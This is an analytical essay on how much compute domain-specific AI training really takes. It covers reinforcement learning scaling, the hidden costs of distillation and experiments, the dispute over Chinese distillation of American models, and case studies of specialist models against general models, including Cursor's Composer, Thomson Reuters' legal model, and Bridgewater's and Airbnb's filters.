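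Heavily trained models can still improve despite this flattening. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already received a lot of it for programming. Its score rose from 44.2 to 50.0 percent on the company's own FrontierCode benchmark and from 21.5 to 27.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work. Those gains are useful, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, so the extra training closed only a small part of the gap.

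### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Reinforcement learning took little compute in 2025 partly because developers had only begun to scale it. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, its first two main reasoning models, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Reinforcement learning can't keep scaling this way for long without large budgets. In R1-Zero, it used 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase would bring that to 37.5 percent and raise total training compute by only about a third. A second tenfold increase would bring it to 375 percent and make the total about 4.6 times the original, roughly a year of growth at the historical rate. After that, any further increase in reinforcement learning would raise the whole training budget almost in proportion.

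SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came entirely from later training stages and more reinforcement learning compute. If that is right, it is strong evidence that progress can continue without larger pretraining runs, but not that it can continue without more compute, since OpenAI was rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning.

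Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so reinforcement learning's current share is uncertain. The trend toward more expensive runs is clearer. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, warns that full reinforcement learning at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for most groups, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. A small run can still produce a large gain on a model that has had little reinforcement learning, but probably not on the best models.

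### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

Comparing many finished models built with similar pretraining compute can also show how far later training can go. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, mostly from open models on a public leaderboard. The models had been through every kind of later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each test, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 percent of models with about the same pretraining compute exceed. The table gives the values at 10²⁴ FLOP.

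| Test | Attainable score | Change in the curve over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some increase |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | Clear increase |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

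To check whether the limit changed over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent, so each two or three months of better techniques had barely moved the limit. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models kept exceeding it.

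In the same study, base models already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, leaving little for later training to add, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A developer who wants a model that knows more therefore seems to need more pretraining, while one who wants better mathematics can gain a lot from later training.

The contrast is even sharper at a fixed model size. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Part of the gain comes from more pretraining rather than better later training, because developers now train small models on far more text. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by compute instead of size, the attainable MATH score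 had risen mainly for models with the most pretraining, and there was little sign of improvement at lower budgets. This counts against the idea that good technique can replace a large base model.

These limits describe common practice and are not fixed. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, yet R1 scored 84.0 percent on MMLU-Pro and 71.5 on GPQA's difficult Diamond subset. Those scores are far higher than a threefold increase in compute would explain on these curves. The testing method probably accounts for much of the difference. The leaderboard scores multiple-choice tests by the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason first, so the results miss most of what reinforcement learning improves. Zhang and colleagues expect that a new type of training could raise the limits.

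The curves also count only the compute used to pretrain the base model. A developer can raise the score attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining by using a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, or by fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, and the chart doesn't include that extra compute.

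## Compute hidden in teachers, synthetic data and experiments

The argument's second premise is that domain training costs little in total, but published figures usually leave out the cost of the base model, any teacher model and failed experiments. How much of that cost to count depends on the goal. A developer trying to match an existing model can use other companies' models and methods without paying to create them, but for the field to reach a level that no model has reached, someone has to pay for all of them.

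### What a student costs without its teacher

Distillation originally meant something narrower than training on another model's answers. For each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability p to every possible next token, and the student adjusts its own probabilities q to match the whole list. It does this by minimising

−Σ p × log q

summed over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives 70 percent to "contract" and 25 percent to "agreement". The student learns that both words fit, whereas ordinary text would show it only the word the writer chose. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this doesn't work with models that companies offer only through an online service, because the service doesn't reveal the necessary probabilities. Developers who distil those models train on the text they write, which researchers also call synthetic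 data.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's early language model BERT, is a well-known example of the original method. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. That 3 percent covers only the student, DistilBERT, and not its teacher, BERT. A developer who had to train both would have used 103 percent of BERT's compute and ended up with a slightly weaker model. The saving comes from reusing the teacher. If ten such students shared one teacher, the average compute per student, including a share of the teacher's training, would be 13 percent of BERT's.

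Microsoft's Phi models, which first appeared in 2023, relied on synthetic data instead. Microsoft trained these small models on heavily filtered web pages and on textbook-style lessons written by larger models. The six-times rule counts the compute used to train a Phi model on those lessons, but not the compute used to write them or to train the model that wrote them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) left distilled models out of its estimates of algorithmic progress for this reason.

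Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Lambert's team used millions of GPU hours to generate it for Olmo 3, an open model. The team relied on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits because it couldn't have afforded the hardware. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU hours, though on different chips.

### s1 and its 1,000 examples

s1 is one of the cheapest reasoning models on record. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics cards, or about 7 card-hours. They also tested making the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to find its own mistakes.

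| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with longer reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Even so, a rise from 8 correct answers to 15 is large for seven hours of training.

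Preparing the 1,000 examples took a lot of work that was not part of the final training run. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, and Gemini wrote reasoning for every one. After removing badly formatted examples, they had two Qwen models attempt the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the attempts. They dropped questions that either Qwen model could solve, had Claude sort the rest by subject, and favoured those with long reasoning.

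Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave a score of 36.7 percent on the AIME, compared with 50.0 percent for the filtered set. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 percent, which is one more correct answer, but took 394 GPU-hours. Filtering avoided most of that training compute, but only because other models had already processed the full collection.

The final run used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at their full rated speed. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it once. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini, the teacher, but if it were the same size as the student, writing all 59,000 answers would have taken about 20 times as much compute as training the student for one pass through 1,000. Pretraining the base model took far more compute than either. Muennighoff and colleagues say only that it covered trillions of tokens,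 but even two trillion would take 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, over 15,000 times the final run.

The base model probably supplied most of the ability too. Claude graded only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 answers as correct, so the examples are very unlikely to have worked by teaching the model reliable mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason from its pretraining text and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. If so, s1 shows how little further training it can take to bring out an ability that a large training run has already created.

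### How much a follower can save

Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on its outputs:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
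| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student scores within 14 points of its teacher on MATH, but it falls 51 points behind on the harder AIME. A developer who measured only MATH would greatly overestimate how much compute distillation can replace. Epoch AI reports the same problem in its efficiency estimates, which put the savings at several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

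The evidence is thinner for broad ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation explains at most part of this result. Human raters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute severalfold across many domains, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a developer who wants only a narrow ability.

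Training the student itself takes little compute. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the six-times rule, roughly one four-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's V3.

A follower can also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 perhaps ten times that, though the o1 figure is a guess. But copying takes time, and leading developers keep improving while a follower trains its model. They can also copy ideas that followers publish.

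### What the field spends on experiments

Frontier developers have to find out for themselves what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. That includes a reported $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research, which Epoch AI inferred from a reported $1 billion charge that OpenAI was spreading over several years. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about a tenth of the total, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million.

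*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research and training compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which it would be about 12 percent.

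The rest of the money paid for synthetic data, basic research, models the companies never released and small-scale tests before large runs, as well as failures. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Even if counting experiments raises the compute for a domain run tenfold, domain training may still take little compute relative to the original pretraining run, which needed experiments too. If both need them in the same proportion, a domain run that uses 1 percent as much compute as the original still uses 1 percent as much when experiments are counted for both. Domain training would lose this advantage only if it needed far more trial and error for its size. That is possible, since a small run can follow a long search for the right data or reward, but developers rarely publish how much compute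 the search took.

Individual discoveries have often needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics cards. That is less than twice the upper limit for s1's fine-tuning run. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though testing some of them required many chips.

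By Barnett's count, researchers could have developed about half of these innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. This favours the view that methods can keep improving without ever-larger compute budgets. But the count covers only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and most later checks that an idea still helps in a large model. Barnett also included only innovations in pretraining, not in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

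The compute used per innovation has also been rising, by about 2.5 times a year when innovations that used almost no compute are excluded. At that rate, a typical innovation would need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Part of this growth may just reflect researchers using the chips they have. Compute for leading models is growing faster, at fivefold a year, so a typical experiment is becoming a smaller fraction of the largest training runs.

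Barnett's small numbers are compatible with OpenAI's large bill. A successful idea may take little compute to test, but a developer has to test many ideas to find it. The developer then has to check it at larger scale, because some methods help more in large runs and others stop helping. A later developer that already knows which ideas work should be able to skip much of this and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that prediction but Z.ai's share doesn't, so three companies aren't enough to confirm or reject it.

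### The dispute over Chinese models

How much trailing AI developers gain from training on leading models' outputs became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites a US official who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

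Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because one expensive query can be used many times. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. It describes a deliberate effort to acquire step-by-step reasoning, which it presents as the most expensive ability to build.

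These documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of the progress it explains. The amount of data gives a better idea. Lambert estimates that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to matter much, although Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service.

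The best argument against distillation as the main cause comes from Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a teacher's examples mostly give a model a starting point, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The model has to generate those attempts itself, so a developer can't rely on a teacher's compute to produce them. Millidge cites R1-Zero as evidence that a model can learn to reason this way without a teacher's worked examples. The evidence is strong but imperfect, because the pretraining text of V3, R1-Zero's base model, included some answers written by OpenAI's models.

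Millidge also points out that American companies pay experts in fields such as mathematics and medicine to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could hire their own. Distillation would then be a cheaper substitute for human work rather than a necessity. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but likewise said they don't fully explain Chinese progress, citing original research that American scientists recognise.

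The two sides also disagree about how good distilled models are. A White House memorandum that month said that models from unauthorised distillation don't match the original's performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true and cited the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed GLM 5.1's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, which is an impressively short lag for a company with far less compute.

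Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers substantially, but doesn't establish that it helps them more than anything else does. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

Cutting off access to American models would be a more direct test. The gap should widen if distillation is the main cause, but Millidge expects little effect. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because in November 2026 the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and those limits could also widen the gap.

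## Specialist models against the next general model

Even a cheap domain training run is of limited use if the next general model does the same work better a few months later. From 2023 to 2025, general models overtook prominent specialist models in finance, medicine and competitive programming. In 2026, several companies reported specialists that matched or beat the general models of the day. Most of these companies were testing their own products, and the specialists' clearest advantages are in cost and speed.

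### The bitter lesson

The best-known reason to expect specialists to lose comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton based the argument on 70 years of AI research:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers can soon use far more of it.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a field into their systems, which helps at first.
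3. These systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that improve with more computation, namely search and learning.

In chess, many researchers tried to capture how strong players understand the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. Something similar happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning replaced hand-written rules about sounds and shapes.

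If domain training is another way of building in human knowledge, Sutton's argument implies that specialist models will lead briefly and then fall behind. The main objection is that choosing training data does not fix a model's knowledge the way a programmer's rule about pawns fixes a chess program's. A developer who adds court judgments to the training text leaves the learning to the same general method, and a larger model can learn more from them, as the larger Minerva models did from mathematics. The developer can also reuse the judgments with the next base model.

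The objection is largely right, but it doesn't hold for every specialist model. Choosing data can also build in assumptions that stop helping at scale, as Mohri and colleagues found with filtered web text. Many specialist systems have hand-designed parts, such as rules for choosing among answers. And if the domain text is public, the developer of the next general model can train on it too.

### Specialists that general models overtook

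The financial data company Bloomberg built an ambitious early specialist model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes training the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. By the six-times rule, this took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, but OpenAI had released its general model GPT-4 two weeks before the paper appeared.

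*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT on public tests. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 percent and BloombergGPT about 43 percent. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news and classifying headlines. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places.

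Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a hundred times as much as BloombergGPT's. Devoting half of a training run to finance didn't make up for a difference that large. But Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, so we can't infer much from the result about training that uses little compute and starts from a strong base model.

In medicine, a general model overtook a specialist one without any further training. Google's Med-PaLM 2, fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5 percent in May 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Six months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.2 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4. Both results came from companies with a stake in the model they tested, since Nori, Lee and colleagues worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's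 largest investor.

GPT-4 scored about 82 percent with a plain prompt. Medprompt finds practice questions similar to the one at hand and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. Medprompt also uses medical data, but it does so while the model is answering, and it uses more computation for each answer.

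In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models to see whether the medical training had helped at all. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and checked whether the differences were larger than chance would explain. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1 percent of comparisons, worse in 38.2 percent, and not clearly different in the rest. A likely reason is that the base models had already seen a lot of medical text.

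In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its own models, one specialist and one general. It made the specialist, o1-ioi, by training its o1 model further on programming with reinforcement learning and adding a procedure designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and used hand-designed rules to choose 50 to submit.

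At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general reasoning model, which scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem and without o1-ioi's hand-designed procedure. On Codeforces, a website that gives programmers chess-style ratings, o1 reached 1,673, o1-ioi 2,214 and o3 2,724.

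This fits Sutton's argument well, because the contest procedure helped for a few months and then a model with more training did better without it. That model, o3, had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the output of its faster one. But the result isn't evidence against domain training itself, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of that went to programming.

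### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built a specialist from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 32 billion active parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued the model's pretraining, mainly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model worked with the same tools it would have in Cursor's product.

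The table gives Cursor's own test results in percent. CursorBench uses tasks from the daily work of Cursor's engineers, and the other two tests are public. All scores come from runs in Cursor's software, except the Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.6, which Cursor took from the public leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, the base | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
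| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench, but only 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14 on the other public test. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's. Part of the 9-point gain may therefore come from fitting the model to Cursor's software rather than from better programming.

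Cursor considers public tests a poor guide to real work. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. These are good reasons to prefer CursorBench, but a test drawn from one company's work may also favour a model trained around that company's tools. GPT-5.4 still scored higher than Cursor's model on CursorBench.

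Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it uses the same base model as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2 percent, up from 52.2 for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6 at its default setting and 64.8 at its highest, while GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 and 64.3.

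An independent test put Composer 2.5 slightly further behind. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that it came third with 63 points on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines three coding tests. Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, both with high reasoning settings and their developers' own software. Composer 2.5 was much cheaper, at $0.44 per task compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Prices include each seller's margin, so this doesn't mean that Opus used nine times as much computation.

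### How much of Composer 2.5 was Cursor's own training

Composer 2.5 is weak evidence that domain training can work with little compute, because Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot had used to build the base model, Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the model's product page, 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning, and the remaining 15 percent covers Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5.

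Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued with about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. By a rough estimate using the six-times rule, the two stages together took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's part would then be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

Cursor doesn't explain how it calculated the 85 percent. If it counted chip hours, its share of the arithmetic is lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Even if reinforcement learning were only a third as efficient, Cursor would have used almost twice as much arithmetic as Moonshot. Moonshot had already described the work on Composer 2 as "high-compute RL training" in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

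Composer 2.5's training focused on one domain but still used a substantial amount of compute. It supports the claim that concentrating compute on one field can bring a model close to the best general models in that field, but not the argument's second premise, that this takes little compute.

Cursor's next large training run was for a general model. When it launched Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times the total compute that went into Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 40 percent of the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra.

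Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, gave more details at the company's first conference in June. According to *Just Acquired by Musk* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, the model has 1.5 trillion parameters, was trained on over 100,000 graphics cards and is meant for general use, not only programming. In another Chinese report on the conference, by Jiqizhixin (2026), Truell calls scaling up the only lasting competitive advantage at this stage.

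In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the companies intended the model to compete with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. In the announcement, Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6, a general model released two days earlier, as an early look at what the two could build together.

Cursor's change of direction is weak evidence for Sutton's view. The company was well placed to judge how much further training could still improve Kimi K2.5, but the partnership also gave it access to far more chips than before. A company with that many chips has good reason to train its own base model even if specialisation still improves results.

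### Thomson Reuters's legal model

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, built its legal model with something closer to the modest training run on which the argument depends. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company started from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 model, continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens and then trained it on legal, tax and journalistic work. The company's announcement had mentioned only an open-source foundation, but its chief technology officer named Qwen in an interview, according to *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026).

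Chen and colleagues estimate that all the training took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the number of chips and the hours they ran. This is probably too high. More than half of it is continued pretraining, for which they assume the chips reached 85 percent of their peak speed, far above Epoch AI's 15 to 35 percent. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so the six-times rule gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP for that stage, a twelfth of their figure.

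Either way, Thomson Reuters's training run was small compared with the training of its base model, Qwen3.5. Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.5, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Thomson Reuters's run added at most about 12 percent to that.

The final run cost under $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts, experiments and infrastructure that the company can use again. The final run was about 1 percent of the total, a much smaller share than at OpenAI or the two Chinese companies that published their accounts.

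The company also ran the tests. The table compares the larger Thomson model with its base and two general models, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.5, the base | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average of ten categories | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax, average of two categories | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
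| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

Legal training raised Qwen3.5's average score on law by 5.1 points, and the resulting model, Thomson, matched Opus 4.8. But when Thomson appeared in August, GLM-5.2, a general model from June, was only 0.3 points behind. A company that switched from Qwen3.5 to GLM-5.2 would have gained almost as much in law. Thomson Reuters could also repeat its training on GLM-5.2, and the value of its method depends largely on how much that would raise the score.

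The tie with Opus 4.8 also depends on the choice of tests. The law average includes several tests that the company created. On the seven legal benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list as public, Thomson averaged 69.6 percent, up from 63.2 for Qwen3.5. Opus 4.8 averaged 72.5. On the US bar exam questions, for example, Thomson scored 90.8 percent, compared with 94.7 for Opus 4.8 and 95.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

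The researchers also had 35 lawyers and legal editors compare answers without knowing which system had written them. Over more than 3,000 tasks, the reviewers preferred Thomson overall to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its advantage was clear on legal questions, but results on general questions were mixed. Thomson could also search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems had only web search. Chen and colleagues describe this as a comparison of whole products, so it can't show how much the legal training contributed.

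Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters' own model, Thomson, handles only 5 to 10 percent of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. Thomson is used mainly to analyse large numbers of documents, such as the contracts that lawyers review before a merger. CoCounsel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work. Thomson Reuters has good reason to prefer its own model, so this division of work suggests that the model's advantage is mainly in high-volume work.

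### Two filters for private judgments

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to decide which documents its investors should read. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes six tasks, such as judging whether a news article matters to a senior investor or finding where the standard text in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors supplied the correct answers. The firm's researchers worked with Thinking Machines, which sells the fine-tuning service they used, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

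General models averaged about 50 percent when given a simple description of each task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to between 74 and 78 percent, and automatic methods for improving the prompt did not raise it further. The investors expected a system they could trust to score at least 80 percent. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned an open model on expert-labelled examples, and it outperformed every general model they tested at a fraction of the cost.

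Newer general models were only slightly better. With expert instructions, Anthropic's models went from 77.2 percent for Opus 4.6 in February to 78.0 percent for Opus 4.8 in May. OpenAI's went from 75.8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 78.2 percent for GPT-5.5 in seven weeks. This is unusually direct evidence that a specialist's lead isn't shrinking quickly, but it covers only a few months, and GPT-5.5 was already within 2 points of the investors' threshold.

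Progress here is likely to be slow because no amount of public text would teach a model exactly what one firm considers relevant. A small company's stock market debut, for example, is relevant to finance in general but not to a Bridgewater investor who follows whole economies. Better instructions helped so much because the experts could put much of their judgment into words. Fine-tuning can capture some of what they couldn't explain.

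Airbnb uses a filter to check whether user content breaks its pricing and payment rules. The filter runs thousands of times a minute and has to answer within 200 milliseconds. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that Airbnb fine-tuned a small version of Google's open Gemma 4 model, with about 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of its own examples. Airbnb tested the model itself, but it uses the filter rather than selling it.

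The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) and recall (the share of violations the model catches). On 10,000 examples left out of training, fine-tuning raised the F1 of Airbnb's model from 0.563 to 0.902. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of about 0.88. The comparison slightly favours Airbnb's model, because the researchers chose the cutoff that maximised its F1, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave only a yes or no.

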